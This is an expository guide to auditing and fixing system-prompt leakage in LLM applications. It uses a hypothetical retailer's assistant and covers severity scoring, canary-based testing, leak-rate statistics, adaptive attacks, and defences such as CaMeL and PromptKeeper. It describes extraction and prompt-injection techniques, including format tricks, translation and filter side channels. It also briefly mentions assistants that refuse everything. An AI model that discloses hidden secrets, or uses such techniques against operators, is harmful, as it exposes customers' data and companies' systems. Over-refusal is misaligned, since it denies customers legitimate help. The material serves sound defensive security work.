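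Google (2023) made reports of prompt extraction from its AI products eligible for payment "only when sensitive information is present" in the extracted text. A copy of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* from March 2025 has the same condition. Google moved AI issues to a separate programme in October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists theft of sensitive data and unauthorised actions among the problems the new programme covers, and prompt injection and jailbreaks among those it excludes. The article doesn't mention system prompts, so it doesn't show whether Google kept the condition.

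OpenAI's rules leave more room for interpretation. In a 2024 version of its security programme, OpenAI excluded issues with the content of prompts and replies unless they had a further security impact that it could verify directly. It also paid nothing for findings in the lowest category, "informational". In March 2026, it launched a second programme, for safety and abuse problems (OpenAI, 2026). This programme covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, and vulnerabilities that expose other proprietary information. A researcher could argue that one of OpenAI's own system prompts is proprietary information, but OpenAI doesn't mention system prompts in the announcement.

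The new programme also requires that a prompt injection succeed in hijacking a victim's agent at least half the time. This helps OpenAI filter out reports of attacks that worked by luck, but an auditor shouldn't apply the same threshold to leaked secrets. If the retailer's assistant reveals a password once in 100 attempts, the attacker has it and doesn't need the assistant again.

Bounty rules are an awkward guide to severity for a company like the retailer. They set out what a company will pay researchers to find in its own products, whose developers presumably know what is in the prompts. A client who commissions an audit may not know what is in its prompts. Microsoft can decline to pay for a leaked Copilot prompt without considering whether someone at an online shop pasted a database password into the shop's prompt.

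### How a prompt without secrets can help an attacker

A leaked prompt can make a later attack easier to plan even if it contains no password. An attacker who reads a rule about which requests to refuse learns what wording to avoid. In OWASP's example, a prompt forbids offensive content, external links and code execution. An attacker reads these rules, then uses a prompt injection to get around them and run code on the company's system.

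Leaked tool schemas can also help an attacker, as in the example of the lookup function's customer number. They may also reveal a rarely used tool that an attacker would never discover just by chatting with the assistant.

A prompt can also reveal a trust boundary, the point where an application starts to treat a request as coming from someone with more rights. In an example from SecureFlag, a customer-support prompt says that users with a certain membership code go to a premium agent, so an attacker who learns the code can claim to be a premium member. This works only if the application accepts users' claims about themselves without checking them, so the code doesn't help if the server takes the membership level from the customer's account.

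All these examples are invented, and they show that a leak could help an attacker but not how often it does. Meiri (2026) offers observations from real products in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*. The research group Meiri leads at the security company Akamai studied more than 170 AI assistants and found that an assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive data and still reveal its tools, its limits and the sources it draws on. According to Meiri, an attacker can use this information to turn a generic attack into a highly targeted one.

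The observation supports the claim that such details leak, but it doesn't show that they help attackers succeed more often, because Meiri doesn't give success rates with and without them. Akamai also has a commercial interest in the question, as it is about to offer customers a detector for this kind of probing.

Two cases described earlier come closer to evidence that a leak helps an attacker. The Quarkslab testers obtained a support assistant's hidden context in stages, and each leak may have helped with the next. But once they found that asking for raw JSON worked, they might not have needed the earlier leaks. The extraction program ExtraHerO, which builds on earlier answers, recovered more keywords than a direct request, but its template and the LLM that writes its questions may explain the difference. In both cases, the result was further extraction, not stolen data or unauthorised refunds.

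A fair test would give two groups of attackers the same application and number of attempts, and show the system prompt to only one group. The difference in success rates, which would measure how much the leak helped, would probably be small for rules that users can work out by watching the assistant, and larger for details that ordinary replies don't reveal, such as the parameters of a rarely used tool.

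An auditor working for one client can run a simpler test. If the leaked schema names a function that looks up orders, the auditor can try using that name to read an order from a second test account. If this works, it is a separate finding, and the auditor can rate its severity without guessing what attackers might do. A failed attempt shows little about whether the schema could be used in other ways.

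### Three prompts, three ratings

In OWASP's 2026 edition, the severity of Hidden Context Exposure varies. SecureFlag explains that it is informational if the context contains no secrets or security-relevant logic. It can be critical if the context contains credentials, or if the application relies on the context staying hidden to enforce permissions, and an attacker could then steal data on a large scale or gain more privileges in a connected system. Invicti also lists remote code execution as a possible consequence in critical cases.

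Suppose the retailer has three versions of its support assistant, each with a different system prompt. The auditor sends each version the same message ten times, and seven of the ten replies from each contain the full prompt. The transcripts differ by only a line or two.

| Version | Line that determines the rating | What an attacker gains | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style prompt | Instructions to be friendly and brief | Nothing of use | Informational |
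| Refund prompt | A $150 limit, with no check outside the model | A target for dishonest claims, and a rule to talk the model out of | Medium |
| Password prompt | A working password for the order database | Access to all customers' orders without the assistant | Critical |

The style prompt gets the lowest rating because the retailer would lose nothing if it published the text. The auditor still has a reason to record the leak, because the next developer to edit the prompt should know that users can read it, especially before adding sensitive information.

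Rating the refund prompt "Medium" is a judgement. It assumes that the retailer's payment system pays whatever refund the assistant approves, and that the auditor hasn't managed to get a refund above the limit approved. A dishonest customer who knows the limit could claim that a $149 lamp arrived broken, but could also have found the limit by trying different amounts. The greater danger is that a customer could get a larger refund if the model doesn't follow the prompt, because nothing else enforces the limit.

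A high rating would be easy to defend if the auditor persuaded a test version of the assistant to approve a $5,000 refund, or if an attacker could collect hundreds of small refunds automatically. If the server checked every refund against the limit, the leak would reveal only a number and deserve a low rating. SecureFlag's description of the critical end of the scale also mentions authorisation, but in connection with large-scale data theft or greater rights in another system. Unauthorised refunds of this size are much less serious.

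The password prompt is critical, assuming the password works, an attacker can reach the database from the internet, and the account can read and change every order. The auditor should check these points with the client's permission. If the password had expired, the leak would show little more than a bad habit of putting passwords in prompts. If the database accepted connections only from the retailer's own server, an attacker would first need a way into that server, and the rating could fall to high or medium.

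All three ratings are based on the same seven replies out of ten. The success rate measures how easily an attacker can get the text, but not whether that text is harmless or contains a password. The share of the prompt that leaked doesn't show this either, since the password line might be only 2% of the text.

### What CWE and CVSS record

Auditors usually assign a finding a weakness class from CWE, MITRE's public catalogue. SecureFlag refers readers to CWE-200, the exposure of sensitive information to someone not authorized to see it. This class fits the password prompt, but it describes the outcome rather than the mistake, so MITRE discourages auditors from using it as a root cause. It also applies only if the information is sensitive, which is disputed for the style prompt.

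CWE-1427 describes the mechanism more closely. It covers applications that build LLM prompts from outside input in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' text from the developer's instructions. If the auditor used prompt injection, it would apply equally to all three versions of the assistant, so it doesn't indicate what leaked. It also doesn't cover cases where a customer learns the refund limit from ordinary conversations. Older classes are more informative about two of the prompts. CWE-798 covers passwords written into a program, and CWE-862 covers missing authorisation checks, such as the lack of a server-side refund limit.

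The next field in the report is usually a CVSS score. The scores below use CVSS 3.1 and assume that any signed-in customer can carry out the attack over the internet (AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N). The remaining metrics rate the effect on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none, low or high, and show whether the damage stays within the vulnerable component (S:U) or reaches a separate one (S:C).

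| Version | How the auditor interprets the leak | Remaining letters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style prompt | The text isn't confidential | S:U/C:N/I:N/A:N | 0.0, none |
| Style prompt | The text is confidential because the retailer hid it | S:U/C:L/I:N/A:N | 4.3, medium |
| Refund prompt | Only the disclosure counts | S:U/C:L/I:N/A:N | 4.3, medium |
| Refund prompt | Improper refunds count too | S:U/C:L/I:L/A:N | 5.4, medium |
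| Password prompt | The attacker can read orders | S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N | 6.5, medium |
| Password prompt | The attacker can read, change and delete orders in a separate system | S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H | 9.9, critical |

A competent auditor could defend either score for the style prompt. If text is confidential simply because the retailer wants it hidden, a page of advice on greetings gets the same 4.3 as the refund limit. The scores for the password prompt range from medium to critical because they depend on what the database account can do and whether the database counts as a separate system, and an auditor can't learn either from the transcript of the leak.

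CVSS also has no field for how often an attack works. The closest field, attack complexity, can only be low or high. An auditor who set it to high because the model sometimes refuses would reduce a score of 4.3 to 3.1, which is low severity. Another auditor with the same results might leave it at low, since repeating a message takes no skill. Lakera, a security vendor, says that even for ordinary software, CVSS scoring is inconsistent and has difficulty representing chained attacks, where one flaw opens the way to another. A leaked prompt is often the first step in such a chain.

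### The AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP is developing an addition to CVSS called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). According to Spektion, a security vendor, the calculation starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and then adds an assessment of ten factors that can make a flaw in an AI agent more dangerous. Lakera says these include the agent's autonomy, memory and interactions with other agents. In version 0.8, OWASP also includes a multiplier for the level of threat and a factor for protections already in place.

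These additions would help an auditor distinguish between the retailer's assistant and a less restricted one. A leaked rule does less damage in an assistant that can only look up orders than in an agent that issues refunds, sends emails and remembers earlier conversations. AIVSS leaves the AI-specific part of the calculation to the organisation using it, so the retailer could take its own tools and limits into account. However, two companies' scores for the same flaw may not be comparable.

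OWASP includes a caveat about ordinal and interval scales. An ordinal scale ranks things without fixing the distances between them, so an agent rated 1 for autonomy doesn't necessarily have twice as much autonomy as one rated 0.5. Arithmetic on such ratings can produce a score that looks more precise than the judgements behind it.

AIVSS may also be awkward to apply to a custom prompt. Spektion says it depends on a published CVE identifier with a CVSS 4.0 score. The public CVE register is for flaws in products that many organisations use, and a prompt on one shop's website wouldn't normally get an entry. The auditor would have to work out the base score and again decide whether the style prompt is confidential. To decide that, the auditor needs to read the prompt and find out what the rest of the application does with each line, because information about the agent's memory and autonomy can't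 settle it.

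## How is leakage tested, and what does a clean result prove?

Once the auditor has rated the line with the $150 refund limit, the client will want to know how readily the assistant discloses it. Suppose the limit leaks in six of 200 test conversations, then in none of another 200 after the retailer makes a change. How strongly the second result suggests that the leak is fixed depends on how the auditor chose the attempts and recognised a leak, and on the statistics of a 200-conversation sample.

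### Setting up the test

The auditor first asks the client for the actual hidden context. AppSec Labs, a security testing firm, requires the operator's real system prompt for its extraction test, so that testers can check their reconstruction against it instead of guessing. A record of a few complete requests is better than the copy in the developer's files, because it also contains the text the server adds.

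The auditor then plants canaries in a test copy of the application. Each part of the hidden context needs its own canary, because if they all shared one, the auditor could detect a leak but not tell which part it came from.

| Where the auditor plants it | Canary | What its appearance in a reply would mean |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A made-up internal name for the refund policy | The model disclosed the developer's instructions |
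| Tool schema | An odd phrase in the description of the order lookup | The model disclosed the tool description |
| Staff guide to refund fraud | An invented form number | The search fetched a staff document for a customer |
| Order of a second test account | A street that doesn't exist | The server fetched another customer's order |
| Saved note in the second account | An unusual pet's name | Memory crossed from one account to another |

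A canary can also be a unique web link, like those Dragos used. Such a link can show that the text has left the application even if the text never appeared in the chat.

A model may be less likely to reveal a random code than the refund limit, so the auditor can also change the limit from $150 to $137 in the test copy. A model inventing a refund policy might well choose $150 but is unlikely to choose $137. Finding $137 in a reply is therefore evidence of a leak, even if the reply has been translated into French.

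*Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests planting canary phrases in fine-tuning data or document stores, but warns that they can change an application's behaviour and advises using them sparingly. Running some of the same attacks on a copy without canaries would show whether the canaries affected the results much.

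### Running the attempts

Before starting, the auditor has to choose which types of attack to try and how much effort to spend on them. An auditor who stops at the first success, or after running out of ideas, can't turn the results into a meaningful rate. For the retailer, the plan might be 20 techniques with ten conversations each, spread over direct requests, disguised tasks, role-play, unusual output formats and multi-turn questioning. It should also include several languages. In a case IMDA describes, testers found that the safeguards on a manufacturer's internal chatbot could hold in English but fail in Chinese.

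Each attempt starts in a fresh session, with any memory feature cleared. Otherwise, a refusal in one attempt could make the model more likely to refuse in the next, or a partial disclosure could make it more likely to leak. An eight-message conversation counts as one attempt, but the auditor notes which message produced the leak, since the number of messages is a rough measure of the attacker's effort.

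During every attempt, the auditor saves the visible reply, the browser's network traffic and the server's record of tool calls, then searches these and the logs for the canaries. The auditor also separates refusals from blocked requests and errors. If the retailer's software suspends the test account after 60 conversations, the other 140 never reach the model and can't count as clean. The suspension is still worth reporting, because it would slow down a real attacker too.

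Several conditions have to stay the same throughout the test, and the auditor has to record them so that somebody can repeat it:

| Condition | How a change could alter the result |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider may update the model without changing its name |
| Sampling settings | A lower temperature makes unlikely replies rarer |
| Version of the system prompt | One new line can make the model more or less forthcoming |
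| Tools and documents | They add text to the context window and sometimes a route out of it |
| Input and output filters | A filter may stop an attack or remove a leak from the reply |

The test should use the live application's settings. Setting the temperature to zero makes results easier to repeat, but it can hide leaks. If the assistant leaks in 3% of its replies to a particular message, the most probable reply is almost certainly a refusal, and at temperature zero the auditor would see little besides refusals.

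If the application has a filter, the auditor should run the test once with it on and once with it off. The filtered run measures what a customer could obtain, and the unfiltered run measures how often the model itself leaks. If the provider updates the model during testing, the auditor should treat the results from before and after the update as two smaller tests and not pool them.

### Scoring the replies

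With 200 transcripts saved, the auditor needs a rule for deciding which of them contain a leak. Every common method makes mistakes:

| Method | How it works | Typical false alarm at the retailer | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Searches for a fixed string | "150" in the price of a chair | "A hundred and fifty dollars" |
| Text similarity | Counts words or sequences shared with the real prompt | A polite reply that uses the prompt's stock phrases | A translation |
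| Semantic match | Compares the embeddings of the two texts | A general explanation of refunds | One leaked number in a long, harmless reply |
| LLM judge | Asks another model whether the reply reveals the rule | A plausible but invented limit | A hint that the judge doesn't recognise |

An exact match on a canary is the most reliable evidence of leakage, because a unique string has no other reason to appear in the output. The absence of a match is only weak evidence that nothing leaked. Similarity scores are hard to interpret whether they are high or low, as Li and colleagues showed with their reversed calendar instruction.

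An LLM judge can detect paraphrased leaks, but IMDA cautions that judges may give different verdicts on different runs and may favour longer outputs. Even a fairly good judge distorts the count when leaks are rare. Suppose it catches five of the six leaks and wrongly flags 2% of the other 194 replies. It will flag about nine replies, four of them harmless, and the auditor would report a leak rate of 4.5% instead of 3%. A person can easily read nine replies and remove the false alarms, but to find the missed leak they would also have to read many of the replies the judge passed.

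Li and colleagues also score an extracted prompt by its adversarial utility, which is the success rate of a later prompt injection with the extracted text minus the rate without it. On the GPT-4o chatbot, text from even the least useful extraction method raised the rate by 6.67 percentage points. Showing that a leak helps an attacker requires this kind of comparison, but the injections with the extracted text were also worded differently, which may account for some of the gain. The attack's goal was to make the chatbot print a set phrase, so the figure doesn't apply to refunds.

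### Real prompts and invented ones

An auditor who has the real prompt can check whether a reply that looks like a leak is one. If the limit in the test copy is $137, a reply giving $137 is a leak and a reply giving $100 is an invention. The invented limit is still evidence, because the assistant did not refuse the request and might give the real number next time. IMDA recommends recording a compliance rate, the share of cases in which the application tries to supply the sensitive data, even if it gets the data wrong.

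To check vaguer replies, the auditor removes the refund rule from a second copy of the assistant, as a control, and sends it the same messages. If this copy also replies that "larger refunds may need approval", the model can produce that sentence without the rule, and the auditor shouldn't count it as a leak.

Automated scanners often work without the real prompt. Escape's *Information Disclosure*, the documentation for a commercial scanner, describes a fixed catalogue of extraction requests. The scanner confirms a leak if the reply contains phrases typical of system prompts, such as "You are" or "Your role is". A shop's chatbot that writes "You are entitled to a refund" could trigger this check, and so could a prompt that the model made up. The check would miss a French summary of the prompt's refund rule. The scanner is useful for finding replies that a person should read, but a match doesn't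 prove that the prompt leaked.

An outside tester without the real prompt can get better evidence by repeating the request in fresh sessions, as Yang and colleagues did. The replies may still match because the model makes the same guess each time, especially if it bases that guess on help documents retrieved in every session. The tester can therefore also check whether the assistant behaves as the supposed prompt would require. If that prompt sets an approval limit of $137, the assistant should approve $136 and pass $138 to staff.

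After such checks, the tester can fairly claim to have obtained a consistent text that matches the assistant's behaviour on the points tested, but not that it is the complete system prompt. A clean result is even harder to defend, because a tester who doesn't know the hidden rules can't recognise a paraphrase of one.

### Six leaks in 200 conversations

Six leaks in 200 conversations is a rate of 3%, but a second batch of 200 would probably give a slightly different figure, so the auditor wants to know which underlying rates are compatible with the result. Let *p* be the underlying rate, *p̂* the observed rate and *n* the number of conversations. If each conversation leaks independently with probability *p*, then *p̂* varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). In a large sample, *p̂* falls within 1.96 standard deviations of *p* about 95% of the time.

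The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, contains every value of *p* that lies within this distance of the observed rate:

```
(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² · p(1 − p)/n        with z = 1.96
```

At the two ends of the interval, both sides are equal. Collecting the terms in *p* gives a quadratic equation and its solutions:

```
(1 + z²/n)·p² − (2p̂ + z²/n)·p + p̂² = 0

p = [ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)
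```

For *p̂* = 0.03 and *n* = 200, this becomes:

```
p = (0.0396 ± 0.0255) / 1.0192 = 0.014 and 0.064
```

The auditor can therefore report a leak rate of 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. A simpler textbook formula uses *p̂* in place of *p* in the standard deviation and gives 0.6% to 5.4%. That formula fails when the test finds no leaks, because the standard deviation becomes zero and the interval shrinks to 0%.

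### No leaks in 200 conversations

After the retailer's change, the auditor needs only an upper limit. With an underlying rate of *p*, the chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 200 independent conversations are all clean is (1 − *p*)^200. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^200 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015
```

An assistant that still leaked in 1.5% of conversations would produce a clean test one time in 20. This is a one-sided 95% bound, and dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives nearly the same answer. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't distinguish these possibilities. If it is 1.5%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will probably succeed:

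```
1 − (1 − 0.015)^100 ≈ 0.78
```

The two batches provide evidence that the change helped. If it had made no difference, the six leaks could have fallen in either batch, and the chance of all six falling in the first would be about 1.5%. The auditor can report that the change probably helped, but not that it stopped the leak.

More clean attempts tighten the bound, but slowly:

| Clean attempts | Upper bound on the leak rate | Chance of a leak in 100 attempts at that rate |
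|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Those numbers are reasonable for finding common faults but far too small to show that a password is safe. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts, but the formula above gives about 92,000. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 63%.

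### When attempts share a technique

These calculations assume independent attempts, but the auditor's 200 conversations used only 20 techniques, ten times each, and repeats of a technique tend to have the same outcome. Suppose all six leaks came from one technique, perhaps a request for an unusual output format. That technique would have worked in six of its ten conversations, and the other 19 techniques would never have worked.

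The 3% figure now depends more on which techniques the auditor chose than on the assistant's security. If the auditor had added 20 more useless techniques, the rate would have fallen to 1.5% with no change in security. An attacker who finds the working technique has roughly a 60% chance of success per attempt, and a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Publishing the results for each technique lets the client see this.

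Statisticians correct for such clusters by calculating an effective sample size. Here *m* is the number of attempts per technique and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts that use the same one:

```
effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)
```

If *ρ* is 0, all 200 attempts count separately, but if it is 1, the nine repeats of each technique add nothing and the auditor has only 20 observations. In the example with all the leaks in one technique, the usual estimate of *ρ* is about 0.56, which makes the 200 conversations equivalent to about 33 independent ones. A clean result from 33 independent attempts gives an upper bound of about 9%, compared with 1.5% for 200.

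The auditor can't estimate *ρ* from the clean batch, because every outcome in it is the same, and must either use the value from the earlier batch or assume one. The correction also treats the 20 techniques as a random sample of those an attacker might use, which they aren't. The Quarkslab testers had no leaks in their first 130 attempts, for an apparent upper bound of 2.3%, and then found a kind of request that leaked reliably.

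A client's budget is therefore usually better spent on a new technique than on ten more repeats of an old one. Some repeats are still necessary, because a single refusal doesn't show that a technique fails.

### Attackers who adapt

Another weakness of a fixed set of attacks is that developers can tune a model or filter to it, and a real attacker can change approach when an attack fails.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere measured how much difference this makes by testing 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, in tests that used fixed collections of attacks or general-purpose software that wasn't adapted to the defence.

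Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of adaptive attack. Three were automated and used the results of each round to improve the next. One of these followed gradients, one trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and one searched by altering and selecting earlier attempts. The fourth kind was an online competition with over 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand to rule out any that merely exploited a fault in the scoring.

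The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences were designed to keep a model on its task through the layout and wording of its input. On a standard benchmark for AI agents, fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The human participants found 265 successful attacks against one and 178 against the other.

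An auditor who makes 200 fixed attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 13% chance of seeing no successes, even if the attempts were independent. The 95% isn't directly comparable with the 1% because the adaptive attacker could revise an attack many times before it counted as a success or failure. Nasr and colleagues also assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A retailer can slow such a search by limiting the number of messages per customer. The attacks they tested tried to produce harmful content or hijack agents, not extract system prompts, so none of the percentages can be used to predict how often the refund limit would leak.

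The result still applies to leakage tests in that a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence about an attacker who learns from failures. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an LLM attacker reads each reply and changes its approach. When they counted only the attacker's first message, it succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases. The defending model had no memory of earlier rounds, but the attacker could still learn from one session to the next. Whether a test is adaptive therefore doesn't depend on whether it opens a new session for every attempt.

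The auditor should keep the two kinds of test separate. The fixed set of 200 conversations produces a rate that the auditor can compare before and after a change. In a separate adaptive phase, a skilled tester or an attacking agent gets a set budget, such as two days or 1,000 messages, and tries whatever seems promising. The useful result is whether the attacker succeeded and how much effort it took. A percentage would mean little because the attacker abandons failing approaches and may stop at the first success, as the attacker in the Nevan audit did with each model.

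If the adaptive phase finds nothing, the auditor can state that this attacker failed with this budget. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence can't count as robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. Surviving the attacks in an audit doesn't prove that a defence is robust, because a stronger attacker might still succeed.

### What two testing guides ask for

Auditors can base their method on either of two recent published guides. OWASP first released its *AI Testing Guide* in November 2025 and still classes it as an incubator project. Two of its 32 tests, AITG-APP-03 ("Testing for Sensitive Data Leak") and AITG-APP-07 ("Testing for Prompt Disclosure"), are directly about leaks. mastepanoski's *owasp-ai-testing* condenses the tests into instructions for AI agents. The other guide, IMDA's starter kit, covers both sensitive data leaks and prompt disclosure in a single chapter on data leakage.

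| | The two OWASP tests, in the summary by mastepanoski | IMDA's starter kit |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | APP-03: personal data, credentials, business secrets, memorised training data and leaks between sessions. APP-07: system prompt and configuration | Data specific to the application, such as customer records, and technical data, including the system prompt |
| Ways of asking | Repetition, summary, translation, indirect questions, piece-by-piece extraction, encoding | Single and multi-turn requests in several formats, optionally combined with attack techniques |
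| Rules inferred from behaviour | Included in APP-07 | No separate test |
| Measurement | A list of signs that a leak has occurred | Leakage rate, compliance rate, graded scales, number of turns |
| Repetition | No set number of attempts | Several runs, with variance and confidence intervals |
| Useful answers | No separate check | A set of legitimate requests, to detect excessive refusals |

The OWASP tests are the better checklist. APP-07 includes working out hidden rules by observing the application, so an auditor following it would at least try refunds of different sizes. OWASP has separate tests for input leakage and runtime exfiltration, so an auditor who ran only APP-03 and APP-07 could miss data that leaves through logs.

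IMDA gives more help with measurement. Its check on legitimate requests is valuable because an assistant that refuses everything never leaks but is useless to customers. At the retailer, the auditor might add 50 ordinary questions about orders and returns and report how many the assistant wrongly refused. IMDA also tells testers to set a pass mark in advance, document any later change to it, and read the failures even when the application passes. A 99% pass rate may be acceptable in tests for leaks of the refund limit, but not in tests for leaks of the database password.

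IMDA recommends repeating the tests after significant changes to the model, system prompt, architecture or integrations. For scheduled reviews between such changes, it suggests a smaller selection of the original tests. Even if the attempts were independent, thirty conversations without a leak would still be consistent with a leak rate of up to 9.5%. A review of that size could reveal that the assistant had become much worse, but it couldn't confirm the earlier bound of 1.5%.

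## Which fixes work, and how are they retested?

The retailer can change its application so that a leak does no harm, which can be a complete fix because ordinary code enforces it. It can also try to make leaks rarer, but some risk always remains because this depends on how a model responds or how well another program recognises a leak.

### Making a leak harmless

The database password in the tool description is the easiest problem to fix. The model never needed it, so the developer can move it to the server's configuration. OWASP gives the same advice for keys, database names and permission structures. Yang and colleagues found access secrets in about 17 (1.6%) of the applications that leaked in their study. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key for a mapping service into the system prompt.

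Deleting the password doesn't make it secret again, because copies may survive in logs or at the model provider. The retailer also has to issue a new password and revoke the old one so that the database rejects it. This is urgent, because attackers took only hours to try some of the keys that Dragos had planted in prompts.

The refund limit needs a different fix. The retailer can give the assistant a refund function that takes an order number and an amount. The server checks that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, compares the amount with the $150 limit, and either pays the refund or passes the case to staff. If a customer persuades the model to request $5,000, the server sends the request to staff instead of paying it.

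The developer can then delete the limit from the system prompt, but the assistant will no longer be able to tell customers in advance whether a refund will need approval. Customers can still infer the limit, but a monthly cap per customer would stop someone who knows it from claiming $149 repeatedly.

The assistant should have only the current customer's privileges. The lookup function should take the customer number from the login session and ignore any number the model supplies. The document search should check who is asking before it adds passages, so that the staff guide to refund fraud never enters a customer's context window. OWASP also advises using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, so the retailer should keep the assistant that summarises complaints for staff separate from the one that talks to customers.

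### Separating instructions from data with CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that uses ordinary code to control agents that read untrusted text. Suppose an employee asks the staff assistant to summarise a complaint and email the summary to the warehouse. One model sees this request but not the complaint, and writes a short program with those steps. A second model reads the complaint but has no tools, so it can only return text. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

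Instructions hidden in the complaint can't add a step, because the program's structure is already fixed, much like that of a parameterised query. If the complaint supplies a different email address, the interpreter can trace the address to untrusted text and block the call.

CaMeL limits the effect of injected text on an agent's actions more than on a model's written output. The second model could still follow an instruction in the complaint to write a false summary. In the customer chat, the attacker is the user, and CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. If a model that writes replies to customers has the refund limit in its context window, checks on tool calls won't stop it from mentioning the limit.

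### Telling the model not to reveal its prompt

The easiest way to make leaks rarer is to add a line to the system prompt that forbids disclosure. Published tests of such instructions disagree widely, partly because they used different models. In tests by Das and colleagues, one instruction stopped every extraction from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, but attacks on Falcon-3, a small open model, still succeeded 78.7% of the time for one set of prompts. These figures need some caution, because the results table gives identical rates for all three attack queries wherever this defence was on, even though the rates without it differed. Such a match would be a strange coincidence if each rate had been measured separately.

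*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) tested a similar instruction on two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The instruction worked in 18% of cases against extraction attacks, but never against ordinary questions about the assistant. The answers to those questions can also help an attacker reconstruct the prompt.

How effective a fix looks also depends on the measure. Li and colleagues found that an instruction cut the share of keywords their ExtraHerO attack recovered from 49.9% to 14.6%. Similarity in overall meaning fell only from 81.4% to 72.6%, so the attacker still got the gist.

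*Just Ask* (2026) reports only similarity scores for its test of four frontier models from January 2026. A simple instruction reduced the average score from 0.719 to 0.676, although the score for Claude Opus 4.5 rose slightly. A much longer instruction, which described 29 attack techniques and how to respond to them, reduced the average to 0.587.

These reductions may be more meaningful than they look, because similarity scores don't start from zero. When Jiang and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with no system prompt, its replies still scored 73 out of 100 for similarity to the prompt it had never received. The two studies used different software to calculate similarity, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a score of 0.587 may represent little disclosure.

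The wording of the instruction also makes a difference. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, selected 46 system prompts that models had protected against direct requests. They then asked for the same text in other formats. A reasoning model rewrote each prompt to replace its loose confidentiality statement with explicit rules, such as never disclosing any part of the secret and putting this rule above users' requests. The table shows how often one configuration-file format worked before and after the rewriting:

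| Model | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.7% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.1% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.9% | 4.4% |

The rewriting helped all three models, but very unevenly. One attack format became more effective against GPT-4.1 mini, rising from 15.2% to 21.2%. The retest used the same attacks as before, so it didn't cover attackers who had read the new rules and looked for a gap.

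An explicit instruction is still worth including, because it takes only a few lines and seems to do little harm to ordinary answers. Yang and colleagues measured this with LeakBench, which has 50 system prompts, 200 attack queries per model and about 100 ordinary questions per prompt. Defences that only changed the prompt's wording scored between 6.0 and 7.6 out of 10 for useful answers, the highest range among the existing defences tested. These defences also leaked the most, scoring between 5.3 and 7.1 for leakage on a scale that starts at 1.

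### Checking the reply

An output filter compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks close matches. Das and colleagues tested one that blocks a reply if it contains the whole prompt or a long enough run of words from it. The filter kept the attack success rate below 5% in 40 of 45 combinations of model, prompt set and query, but the rate reached 32% in the worst case. This kind of filter takes little compute, but translations and paraphrases of the prompt can get past it.

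Blocking a reply can also reveal information. Jiang and colleagues set up an email assistant with a secret limit of 100 words. The attacker told it to repeat sentences that each stated a different guess at the limit. The assistant repeated the sentence when the guess was far from 100, but a leak detector blanked the reply when the guess was close. The blank replies therefore revealed the limit. A customer could find the retailer's $150 limit in the same way.

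PromptKeeper, the defence that Jiang and colleagues developed, avoids this by replacing a suspicious reply with another answer. To detect one, it calculates how predictable the reply is given the system prompt:

```
M = average over the reply's tokens of
    log Pr(token | system prompt, question, earlier tokens)
```

A reply that recites the prompt gets a high M, because the prompt makes each next word easy to predict. Before the application goes live, PromptKeeper calculates M for many replies written with the system prompt and many written without it. It then compares how common a new reply's M is in each group:

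```
Λ = density of M with the prompt / density of M without the prompt
```

If Λ is below a threshold, the customer gets the reply. Otherwise, the model writes a new reply using a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions. The attacker sees an ordinary answer and can't tell that the detector intervened. The standard threshold is meant to let only 5% of leaking replies through.

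On Llama 3.1 8B, PromptKeeper reduced the similarity score for extraction attacks from 91.0 to 73.1, nearly the same as with no system prompt. Jiang and colleagues report little loss for normal users. LeakBench contradicts this, scoring PromptKeeper's usefulness at only 4.0 to 5.6 out of 10. Yang and colleagues explain that harmless replies in realistic applications vary more in predictability than PromptKeeper allows for, so it replaces too many of them.

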